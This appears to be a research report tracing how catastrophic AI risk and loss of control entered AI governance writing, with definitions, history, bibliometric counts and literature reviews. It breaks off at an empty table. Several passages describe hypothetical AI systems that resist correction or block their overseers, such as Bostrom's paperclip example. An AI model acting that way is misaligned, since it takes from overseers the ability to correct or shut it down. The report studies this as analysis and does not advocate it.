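# How Catastrophic-Risk Concerns Entered Mainstream AI Governance Literature

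## What are catastrophic AI risks, and how can their entry into a literature be traced?

Catastrophic AI risks are possible harms from artificial intelligence (AI) that would do serious damage worldwide or end human life. They include people permanently losing control of AI systems. Mathematicians and philosophers have written about such outcomes since the middle of the twentieth century. AI governance covers the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. For a long time, the officials, lawyers and ethicists who write about AI governance left these risks out or mentioned them only in passing.

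Documents can show when that changed and by how much, and tracing this doesn't require a view on how large the risk is. The analysis needs to distinguish how often authors mention the risk, how much weight they give it, and what they recommend doing about it, because a phrase can spread through hundreds of papers without changing their recommendations.

### The basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *existential risk* in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".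 The second half of this definition includes futures that people survive, such as a stable worldwide tyranny. Bostrom therefore lists badly programmed superintelligence twice in his catalogue of disasters, as a cause of extinction and as a cause of a stunted future.

Many writers use "existential risk" to mean only human extinction, which IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from a think tank on technology and ethics, describes as the more common sense in the literature. Philosophers also still disagree about how to define the broader sense. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value (the worth of possible futures weighted by their probability). In this report, existential risk means a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future.

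*Global catastrophic risk* is a wider term. Bostrom and Ćirković (2008), in their edited essay collection *Global catastrophic risks*, applied it to risks that could do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". On the book's companion website, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the Future of Humanity Institute included an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people, even if some region escapes, but excluded an earthquake that kills 10,000. It saw no need to set an exact threshold between them. The pandemic would still fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Below, "catastrophic AI risk" means existential and global catastrophic risks from AI, including loss of control. *Present harms* are harms from AI already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and loss of privacy.

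Other terms describe AI systems by what they can do. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Both terms are imprecise. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, describes a shift among researchers towards "transformative AI", a term that refers to the size of AI's effects instead of its level of intelligence. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the systems it covers change from year to year.

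*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain it. Official and scholarly definitions vary around that core:

- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes it, refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code treats this as a *systemic risk*, the EU's legal term for a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.
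- *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Its definition covers people who gradually hand decisions over as well as systems that actively undermine control.
- Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, restrict their assessment to systems that seek power and resist correction without any human having intended it.

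Read literally, the EU wording could cover a failure that engineers fix within a day, while the Singapore wording could not. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports searching for a shared definition that decision-makers could use and finding none. Anyone who counts documents "about loss of control" therefore has to say which definition they are using.

Bostrom's best-known example shows how people might lose control of an AI system without malice. A company asks a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system calculates that it could make more by converting the Earth, people included, into a paperclip factory. Its overseers would want to stop it, but it has a reason to block them because stopping would mean fewer paperclips. A more careful instruction may not help. In Burden and colleagues' retelling, a system told to make one million paperclips and then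 shut down can never be fully certain of its count, so it has an incentive to turn the planet into machinery for recounting them.

### From Turing to *Superintelligence*

Worry about catastrophic AI risk is about as old as the computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and closed by saying that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He credited the thought to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* and proposed no remedy. The mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) in the journal *Science*. In a passage quoted in a later commentary, he imagined a machine built to win a war game under badly chosen rules, which might win on points but sacrifice everything its country cared about, including national survival.

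The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism that most later writers relied on. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Although he saw the danger of losing control, the abstract of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

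For decades the discussion stayed at the margins. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge warned that runaway technological progress, which he called the singularity, might cause human extinction. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected the singularity around 2045 and looked forward to it. The astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote a book about other global dangers, placed both men at or beyond "the visionary fringe". Burden and colleagues, who recount all three episodes, class most of the thinking before 2000 as speculation.

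Institutions came next. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. It later turned to studying the dangers, and in 2012 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In July 2008 it hosted a conference on global catastrophic risks, partly to raise academic interest in what its organisers called a neglected area. Rees wrote the foreword to that year's essay collection. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) name three more research bodies that grew out of the same ideas: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Future of Life Institute.

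Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) collected the arguments. As Burden and colleagues summarise it, the case up to that point was that AI capabilities would jump suddenly and produce a goal-directed system able to dominate the world. Almost any goal would lead such a system to catastrophe, because resources and self-preservation help with nearly every goal, so building it would end in disaster unless its designers took great care. Critics have since attacked each step. Paul Christiano argued that slightly worse versions usually precede a new technology, which makes a sudden jump less likely, though he did not think gradual progress was clearly safer. Ben Garfinkel objected to the second step by pointing out that most conceivable aeroplane designs have some windows open in flight, but engineers do not pick designs at random. Burden and colleagues think the case remains at least plausible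 despite these objections.

*Superintelligence* won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk and drew wide press coverage. By 2014, the idea of catastrophic AI risk had a vocabulary, several institutes and a popular book, but most people writing about it still belonged to a small circle of specialists.

### The mainstream, and the two traditions that feed it

*Mainstream AI governance literature* here means policy and ethics papers, ethics guidelines, government reports, strategies and laws on AI whose main purpose is not to address catastrophic risk. This excludes Bostrom's book but includes a national AI strategy that covers skills, investment and privacy, whether or not it mentions extinction. Strictly, it also excludes government documents devoted to catastrophic risk, but this report grades them like the rest because the point at which ministries began to issue them is part of the history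 this report traces.

This literature draws on two research traditions. *AI ethics* deals mainly with present harms, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, breaches of privacy and the energy AI systems consume. *AI safety* concentrates on what happens when AI becomes capable enough to rival humanity for control. Much of it concerns *alignment*, the problem of getting a system to act on the values or intentions of the people it is meant to serve. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström, who says his own sympathies lie mostly with AI safety, describes the difference as mostly one of emphasis.

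Relations between the two camps are poor. Häggström quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety. Aaronson had assumed that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing, then learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström thinks this is overstated but not baseless. He also rejects the labels "near-term" for ethics and "long-term" for safety, since many safety researchers now expect the decisive developments within years. Older documents use those labels constantly, and in them "long-term risks" is often a euphemism for catastrophic ones.

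The division of labour also affects measurement, because a study's results depend on its *corpus*, the set of documents it collects and analyses. A corpus built from ethics journals will probably contain much less about extinction than one built from safety workshops, even if both cover the same year and are analysed with the same method.

### A scale for how much a document makes of the risk

The five-point scale below was devised for this report and is not an established instrument. The right-hand column shows how a short passage from an invented national AI strategy would read at each grade.

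| Grade | Test | The invented strategy |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | The risk does not appear. | "Public bodies will audit their AI systems for bias and publish a register of them." |
| Token mention | The authors name the risk, with no argument and no recommendation attached. | The same text, plus: "Some experts also warn of existential risk." |
| Afterthought | The authors discuss the risk briefly, often at the end or as a distant matter, and no recommendation depends on it. | The same text, plus a closing paragraph: "Future systems might pursue goals that their makers did not intend, and might resist correction. This prospect is remote." |
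| One aim among several | The authors argue for or assess the risk, and at least one recommendation answers it, alongside other aims. | The bias audits stay. A new chapter assesses loss of control and concludes: "Developers must test whether their most capable models can evade shutdown." |
| Core aim | The authors organise the document around the risk. | The title becomes "Keeping Control of Advanced AI". The chapters cover testing, shutdown and emergency powers, and the bias audits move to an annex. |

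Even three vivid pages on extinction are an afterthought if every recommendation would be the same without them. Some cases are harder to judge. For example, two careful readers could grade a promise to "keep the matter under review" differently, because it is a recommendation of the weakest sort.

The scale measures only prominence. A document's stance, meaning whether its authors endorse the risk as real or dismiss it, is recorded separately, because otherwise a surge of rebuttals would look like growing concern. If the invented strategy contained the sentence "Fears of existential risk belong in science fiction," that would still be a token mention, but with a dismissive stance. A whole book written to refute the idea would rank as core aim, also with a dismissive stance.

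### Three ways of tracing the idea

**Keyword counts** are the easiest method. A researcher searches a database for chosen phrases and plots the number of matching documents by year. Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and got 3,437 results in July 2024. The first phrase works well because few people outside the field use it, but the second has other meanings, and some matches were about the threat of illness to an individual. The team grouped documents by shared references, discarded the groups that most team members judged irrelevant, and kept 1,105 documents for the review. Documents with too few shared references also dropped out, so some of the excluded documents may have been relevant.

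Phrase counts also miss relevant texts. The same search would miss Turing, Wiener and Good, who wrote decades before Bostrom coined his term, and the EU's definition of loss of control, which contains neither phrase. A rising count also has to be compared with the growth of the literature. If the number of papers containing the phrase doubles while the total number of AI policy papers also doubles, the phrase's share of the literature has not changed.

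**Coding** means reading each document against fixed questions and recording the answers as categories. Unlike a count, it can capture how much weight a document gives a topic and what stance it takes. In a simple version used by Jehn and colleagues, a team member judged whether the leading documents in each group mainly addressed catastrophic risk or only mentioned it briefly. More elaborate schemes use several readers. In Uuk and colleagues' study, three of the authors independently rated evidence from 19 experimental studies and settled differences by majority vote. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

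Even so, the results depended heavily on the raters' thresholds. They rated one property, situational awareness (roughly, a model's grasp of what it is and what circumstances it is in), "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible". Grades for governance documents have the same problem, especially near the border between an afterthought and one aim among several. Machine coding uses software, often a language model, to answer the questions, which makes it practical to grade thousands of documents. Researchers still need to check a sample by hand, because a program that misclassifies one kind of sentence will tend to do so throughout the corpus.

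**Version comparison** matches passages across successive editions of one text to show what the drafters added, cut or moved. Suppose the invented strategy had a single sentence on existential risk in its 2019 edition, and a chapter and a testing duty in its 2024 edition. Because the issuing body and type of document are the same, the change is harder to attribute to a different mix of sources, which can distort both counts and coding. The method can also detect changes in what a document calls for, even when the vocabulary is nearly the same. However, it covers few governance documents, because most don't go through several editions. Those that do may change because a new government or drafting team took over.

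## How fast has the scholarly literature on catastrophic AI risk grown?

Scholars published about 10 documents on global catastrophic or existential risk in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023, according to Jehn and colleagues. Roughly a quarter of each year's documents focus on AI, which would be around 40 in 2023. The wider field of AI safety has grown much faster since 2023, but most of its papers are technical and few deal with catastrophe directly. No available count isolates AI governance papers that mention catastrophic risk, so their growth can only be inferred from counts of related literature.

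### A small field with AI as its largest topic

Jehn and colleagues sorted the documents from their two-phrase search into topics by *bibliographic coupling*, which treats two documents as similar when their reference lists overlap. Suppose the dataset contained only three papers, one on an AI arms race, one on AI systems that escape oversight, and one on food supplies after a volcanic eruption. All three cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, and the two AI papers also cite *Superintelligence*. The weight of a shared reference is one divided by its number of citations in the dataset, so widely cited references count for less. Bostrom's paper has three citations and adds 1/3 to the link between each pair. *Superintelligence* has two and adds 1/2 to the link between the AI papers. The AI papers therefore have a link of 5/6 with each other but only 1/3 with the food paper, so clustering software would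 group the two AI papers together.

The method produced ten relevant clusters when applied to the real dataset. They cover foundational texts, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism (the use of technology to overcome human limits), food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnology. AI is the largest topic, with climate change close behind. The boundaries are loose because the method uses only references. For example, it put *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's general book on existential risk, in the food security cluster, and several other clusters contain papers that discuss AI.

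Growth from 10 documents a year to 150 over 13 years averages about 23% a year, but it wasn't steady. In 2020, output fell or stayed flat in every cluster except pandemics, probably because COVID-19 drew researchers away from other subjects. The yearly figures still include some irrelevant documents and passing mentions, but these are unlikely to explain the rise, because Jehn and colleagues found a similar trend in a separate collection that researchers had tagged by hand.

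The clusters' shares of the literature have stayed fairly stable since 2010. If AI's share was roughly constant, the number of papers on catastrophic AI risk grew at about the same pace as the rest of the field up to 2023. But the search took place in July 2024, so it would have caught only the beginning of any academic response to ChatGPT, released in November 2022. The AI cluster's size measures attention rather than agreement, because it includes papers which argue that the risk is overstated, as well as work on near-term harms and on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration.

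The governance cluster has shrunk steadily as a share of the literature since the 2000s, when it and the foundational texts dominated. Its largest theme is geoengineering, meaning deliberate intervention in the climate, and much of the rest concerns risk governance in general. Few of its papers deal with AI, so its shrinking share doesn't show that interest in governing AI has fallen. One of those few papers proposes a universal peace treaty, partly to keep states from using a superintelligent system in war.

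About half of the documents that the search found shared too few references with the main group to be clustered, so the yearly figures by cluster leave them out. Jehn and colleagues went through these documents by hand and found important work on AI, including Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 analysis of whether AI poses an existential risk. Only one of the AI texts they picked out focused on a solution, a 2019 paper on whether the United Nations could help manage AI. A large part of technical safety research never reaches a journal because researchers post it on sites such as the AI Alignment Forum.

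The literature also comes from a narrow group of people. Researchers based in the US or the UK produced about 60% of the publications that Jehn and colleagues reviewed, and roughly three quarters of the authors are men. Many of the most prolific authors work at a few institutes devoted to catastrophic risk.

### Counts of AI safety and AI risk

Bibliometric studies of AI safety cover a different and larger body of work. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for papers published from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas of research. They found that the number of papers increased markedly from 2015 onwards. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, contributed the most growth. Two topics closer to loss of control attracted few papers: interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system) and reward hacking (when a system earns a high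 score without doing what its designers wanted).

The team found almost no research on AI policy from before 2018, so concerns about catastrophic risk had little scholarly literature on the subject to enter until then. The research grew strongly over the next two years, but from such a low base that the team saw no point in ranking the journals.

Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched the Scopus database for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords. Their 608 records include 45 from 2022 and 198 from 2024, a fourfold rise in two years. They say they selected the "most cited" publications, so the set may be incomplete. If they left out papers with few citations, the true rise was probably steeper, because recent papers have had less time to be cited.

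A narrower search shows similar growth. Bernardelli and Giudici (2025), in *AI Risk Management*, searched Scopus titles and keywords for "AI risk" or "Artificial Intelligence risk" and found 129 documents, including 9 from 2022, 27 from 2023 and 53 from 2024. They use "AI risk" for anything from model failure and discrimination to job losses and existential threats. One of their ten most cited papers surveys responses to catastrophic risk from AGI, but the others they describe mostly concern responsible business practice, regulation and risk measurement.

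Two newer studies use a language model instead of a keyword search to classify papers by title and abstract, and they also report the total number of papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covered 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. AI safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a team's post on the forum LessWrong, applied a similar method to the three largest machine learning conferences and extended the count into 2026. The table compares the yearly figures from both studies with those of Azmi and colleagues.

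| Year | "AI safety" or "safe AI" in Scopus (Azmi and colleagues) | Safety papers among all accepted papers (*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 31 | 9 of 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 38 | 26 of 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 47 | 31 of 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 45 | 48 of 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 86 | 101 of 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 198 | 370 of 8,905 | 4.2% |
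| 2025 | 120 (to 20 June) | 744 of 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | not covered | 999 of 11,979 (two of three conferences) | 8.3% |

Both columns rise most sharply between 2023 and 2024, as do Silva's figures. The two conference studies are not independent, because they cover many of the same papers and both used DeepSeek models. Azmi and colleagues used a different database and method, which makes the agreement on timing more convincing.

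These counts can include papers that don't discuss catastrophe. Silva defined safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers that include misuse and loss of control. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about the control of untrusted systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. In the LessWrong data, the same four topics account for 101 of 2,328 papers, or about 4%. Policy and governance make up about 1% of the safety papers in both datasets, though governance scholars mostly publish elsewhere.

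The LessWrong team also checked the papers for links to dedicated safety organisations, programmes or funders. It verified a link for 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 (56%) and for 150 of the 954 papers it could check from 2026 (16%). The method misses some links, but the fall is large. Most of the recent growth came from researchers outside the specialist circle, as one would expect of a subject entering the mainstream.

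### Growth compared with what?

In Silva's data, safety papers rose both in number and as a share of accepted papers. The share matters because a rising count may only reflect a growing literature. Papers on AI ethics increased nearly fourfold, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, but their share stayed between 5% and 7% because the conferences were also expanding quickly.

The number of Scopus records for "AI safety" also grew faster than computing research as a whole. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on research standards in AI, lists 475,933 publications in information and computer science for 2019 and 818,642 for 2024, an increase of 72%. Over the same years, the records collected by Azmi and colleagues rose from 31 to 198, an increase of about 540%. The figures come from different searches, but general growth in computing research is too small to explain the gap.

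Much of the apparent surge disappears under a broader definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University trained a model to find articles on anything commonly linked to AI safety, including algorithmic fairness and gender bias. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 such articles from 2017 to 2022, with growth of 315% over the period. *Still a drop in the bucket*, published a year later, reports about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312%. Both times, AI safety made up only about 2% of AI research.

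More recent ETO data suggest a slightly higher share. American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total in ETO's *AI safety* tables, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine made up roughly 10% of AI research in those years, which implies about two million AI articles in total. Safety's share would therefore be a little under 3%. The difference from 2% may not mean much, because ETO changed its underlying data between editions and these percentages are rounded.

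Ideally, this report would give the share of scholarly papers on AI governance that mention catastrophic risk. Calculating it would require counting all AI governance papers, and those that mention catastrophic risk, in the same database. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act*, examined AI governance publications in the Web of Science database, but they studied research trends in relation to the EU's AI law, not mentions of catastrophe. Jehn and colleagues' AI documents cannot supply the count of papers that mention catastrophic risk, because they come from OpenAlex and include work with little bearing on governance, such as papers on the moral status of AI systems.

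### What keyword searches get wrong

A search for "existential risk" also finds papers that use the phrase loosely. Most papers in Jehn and colleagues' pandemics cluster, for example, use it simply to mean that pandemics are dangerous. A search of AI papers would likewise match an article that calls chatbots an existential risk to local newspapers, although it has nothing to do with human survival. Jehn and colleagues recommend "global catastrophic risk" as the cleaner term, but a search for that phrase alone would miss any governance paper that uses "loss of control" instead.

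Uneven access to full texts causes another error. OpenAlex searches every available title and abstract, but it can search the body of a paper only when it has the full text. Suppose 200 papers a year mention existential risk only in the body, and the share with searchable text rises from 20% to 60%. The search would find 40 of these papers a year at first and 120 later, a threefold increase even though the actual number stayed the same. Most of the extra matches would probably be passing mentions, since authors usually put their main subject in the abstract.

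Vocabulary also changes over time. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, which rejects the case for existential risk from AI, El Louadi (2025) observes that Good's "ultraintelligence" has largely disappeared from serious AI research and that technical authors now prefer "frontier AI", "general purpose AI" or "transformative AI", but gives no count to support this. Still, even a modest change of this kind could distort a long-run comparison. If, hypothetically, 80% of authors discussing catastrophic AI risk used "superintelligence" in 2019 but only 20% did in 2025, with the rest writing "frontier AI" or "loss of control", a search for "superintelligence" would understate the literature's growth.

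| Invented literature | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI governance papers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Papers that discuss catastrophic AI risk | 100 (10%) | 300 (15%) |
| Papers that a search for "superintelligence" finds | 80 (8%) | 60 (3%) |

The real number of papers has tripled and their share has risen by half. A search for "superintelligence" alone would show the number falling by a quarter and the share by more than half.

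Correcting the result requires only the search's *precision*, the proportion of matches that are relevant, and its *recall*, the proportion of relevant papers that it finds. The true number of relevant papers equals matches × precision ÷ recall. In the example, every match is relevant, so the 2025 figure is 60 × 1 ÷ 0.2 = 300.

Adding the newer terms to the search improves recall but lowers precision. Suppose the longer search finds 285 of the 300 relevant papers in 2025, along with 215 irrelevant ones that use "frontier AI" when discussing market competition or "loss of control" when discussing aircraft. Counting all 500 matches would overstate the size of the literature by two thirds.

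Precision is fairly easy to estimate by reading a sample of the matches. Juric and colleagues adjusted their searches until about 90% of the sampled results were relevant. Recall is harder to estimate because someone has to look for relevant papers that the search missed. Juric and colleagues reported no figure for recall, but they acknowledged that their search terms could have led them to overestimate or underestimate the field.

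Relabelling can also make the literature appear to grow when it hasn't. If researchers who once described their work as "robustness" began calling it "AI safety" when that term became fashionable, Azmi and colleagues' counts would rise without any new research. The conference studies are less vulnerable to this because their models sort papers by a written definition. Silva chose this approach partly because "alignment" can refer to lining up images as well as to aligning AI with human values.

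Classification by a language model also has weaknesses. Silva had a second model repeat the sorting on a sample, and the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as ethics or safety research 98% of the time. They agreed less on whether ethics or safety was a main goal of the paper or a side note, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but one author reviewed the disagreements and mostly sided with the first model. Both models read only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed a discussion of loss of control that appeared only in the body of a paper.

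## In scholarly papers, is the risk a core aim, an afterthought or a token mention?

No available study measures how prominent catastrophic risk is in a representative sample of AI governance papers, so it is unknown how many mention it only briefly. Existing reviews show that a small body of peer-reviewed work focuses on the risk, while broader surveys of AI safety and AI ethics treat it as one topic among many.

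Jehn and colleagues observed that in many fields existential risk comes up only as a discussion point. An article on hiring software, for example, might recommend audits for bias and then mention at the end that far more powerful systems could one day threaten humanity. A keyword search counts that article the same as a paper devoted to extinction.

### Papers written about the risk

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched the Scopus and Web of Science databases for papers that combined AI with "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", or that used phrases such as "rogue AI". The search returned 233 records. Removing duplicates left 188, screening the abstracts left 110, and reading the full papers left 81.

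The team kept only English-language papers that focused primarily on existential risk, particularly the role of AI. They dropped papers that "only briefly mention X-risks without discussing them further" (X-risk is a common abbreviation for existential risk). The risk is therefore a core aim of the 81 papers almost by definition. These papers can show how authors argue when the risk is their subject, but not how common such papers are.

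Some writers in the corpus expect catastrophe, while a small minority attack the whole discussion. Johnson and Verdicchio, for instance, complain that poor understanding of AI lets futurists present "misleading and sometimes contradictory scenarios".

At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, using a shared coding sheet. They asked how each paper defines AI and its risks, how it handles time and probability, and what social and material conditions it considers. They judged the papers harshly on all three points.

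Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable proportion of the papers tie loss of control to consciousness, sentience or some other inner state. One predicts that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". The papers tend to assume that machines will reach such states rather than show how they could. Many also move from discussing AI to discussing AGI without saying what would count as AGI. These are weaknesses, but the best-known argument for loss of control doesn't depend on consciousness. Bostrom's paperclip system needs only a goal, the ability to plan and enough power to act on its plans.

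Numerical forecasts are very common in the corpus and vary widely. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that systems built on language models could cut the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Graham, who analysed the academic debate on AGI ethics, noted that researchers disagree about when AGI will arrive but many still offer estimates. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make speculation look precise and turn authors into "experts" whose numbers seem to make action necessary.

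Some papers describe a sudden loss of control, in which AI improves itself too quickly for anyone to respond. Others stress how hard such developments are to predict. Bareis and colleagues object that the literature is unclear about which warning signs to watch for. Regulators need to know which signs to measure, even if they already accept that the danger is urgent.

Bareis and colleagues' most important finding for governance is that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, investment, ownership or politics on which any advanced AI system would depend. They link this to who wrote the papers, mostly computer scientists and engineers, with some analytic philosophers. A paper that treats AI as a free-standing agent offers little guidance on which company to regulate or where a government could intervene.

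The exceptions show what a fuller treatment might include:

- Thorstad argues that physical limits and resource constraints would slow any runaway growth in machine intelligence.
- Leggett compares uncontrolled AI with a corporate market system that already manipulates people in pursuit of a return on capital.
- Bajgar and Horenovsky propose to base long-term safety and regulation on negative human rights, such as the rights to life and property and the right not to be tortured. Their approach could cover recommender systems and robotic cleaners as well as far more capable AI.

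Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures in these papers are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that many of the papers argue poorly. Their analysis uses phrases such as "a considerable proportion" and "almost no contribution" without giving counts, so readers can't tell whether a weakness affects 30 papers or 70. An argument also isn't wrong just because it leaves out politics. For example, one paper they cite uses computability theory to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligence, and discussing chip supply would add little to that argument.

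Some of the sceptical evidence is also dated. Thorstad pointed to slowing hardware growth and falling research productivity, but the 2026 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* reports that computing power has grown faster since about 2010 than Kurzweil predicted, and that most predictions about AI's impact over the past five years were too low. Both points weaken the case for dismissing rapid progress as fantasy, though neither establishes that AI will escape control.

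The review by Bareis and colleagues appeared in January 2026, but its corpus covers only two databases and ends in September 2024, partway through the sharpest rise in AI safety publications. Jehn and colleagues used the broader OpenAlex catalogue. If a quarter of the documents they kept are about AI, they have about 275, more than three times as many as Bareis and colleagues reviewed. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critical authors seem to publish outside the two databases, so the lack of political analysis may partly reflect their choice of databases.

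### Why the discarded papers don't reveal the number of token mentions

Bareis and colleagues kept 81 of the 188 distinct papers and discarded 107. They didn't report how many they dropped for each reason, so the number of token mentions among the discarded papers is unknown. Some may have mentioned AI risk only briefly, while others may have discussed a different existential risk at length or matched the search by accident.

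A larger problem is that the team probably never saw most token mentions. Scopus and Web of Science mainly hold titles, abstracts, keywords and references, and seldom full text. Authors rarely put a passing remark in an abstract.

A search of abstracts can undercount token mentions. Suppose that, of 1,000 AI governance papers, ten have extinction as their main subject and mention it in the abstract, five mention it only briefly in the abstract, and another 200 mention it once, in the body. The search would find 15 papers, of which reviewers would keep the ten core papers and discard the other five. Those 15 papers would include one token mention for every two core papers, but the full literature would have 205 for every ten, or more than 20 to one.

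A proper count would start with a random sample of AI governance papers, whether or not they mention the risk. Researchers would search the full texts for a wide range of terms, then read and grade each matching passage. If 10% of a sample of 400 papers mentioned the risk, the 95% margin of error would be about three percentage points. Researchers would then have only 40 papers to grade closely, which is feasible. Deciding which papers count as AI governance would be harder.

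### Loss of control as one risk among many

Two reviews started from broader subjects, so they are better evidence of how catastrophic risk fits among other concerns. Neither measures how many governance papers mention it.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reviews academic writing on large-scale harms to society. A search of Scopus, Web of Science and a legal database found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 after removing duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, which left 112 documents, and the final review included 86. The paper sorts the risks described in those documents into 13 categories and identifies 50 sources of risk, such as opaque models and unclear responsibility.

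The category "Control" covers AI that acts against human interests because of misalignment, loss of control or "rogue AI scenarios". It comes first in an alphabetical list that also includes discrimination, damage to democracy, economic disruption and environmental harm. The team gave no count of papers for each category and did not judge which risks were most likely or severe.

The search design also partly explains why the taxonomy includes loss of control. Five of the 15 risk phrases in the final search contained the words "catastrophic", "existential" or "extinction", and the team began from the EU AI Act, which mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The taxonomy therefore shows that academic work on loss of control can share a framework with work on present harms, but not that the two receive equal attention.

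Counting only the "Control" papers would also miss some discussions of global catastrophe. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons fall under "Warfare", and a separate category covers profound social changes that people may be unable to reverse.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) examines research on AI safety, where one might expect existential risk to be more prominent. It covers 383 papers, selected by screening 2,666 from a database search and 117 found by following references from influential papers. The search closed on 1 November 2023.

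The review sorts the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as errors in input data that make a classifier fail. The smallest covers undesirable behaviour by AI systems, and existential risk is the direct subject of only some papers in that group. Most of the research addresses practical problems in existing systems, including attacks that fool a model and a lack of tools for monitoring it.

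Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use this result to challenge the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They argue that this framing could exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who reject predictions of extinction to resist safety measures. They also say existential risk remains an important subject for research and policy.

Their search terms probably affected the ranking. They looked for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". "Robust" is common in papers about noisy data, so the search would have returned many of them. The team also left out forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and included few preprints. Still, Silva got a broadly similar result by counting conference papers, using a different method and data up to 2025.

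Category names can also mislead. "Lack of control enforcement" sounds like loss of control, but it includes work on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback. That research helps make chatbots useful today and may also matter for controlling more powerful systems, so a reader can't infer from the category alone how much an author cares about catastrophe.

### How one encyclopedia entry changed

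Successive versions of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2020), first published on 30 April 2020, allow a more direct comparison. In a near-final draft from October 2019, Müller (2019) had already placed the singularity last among the main themes. The encyclopedia's Winter 2023 edition, a year after the release of ChatGPT, still had the 2020 text's opening. The revised text refers to the present as "early 2026".

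| | 2020 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
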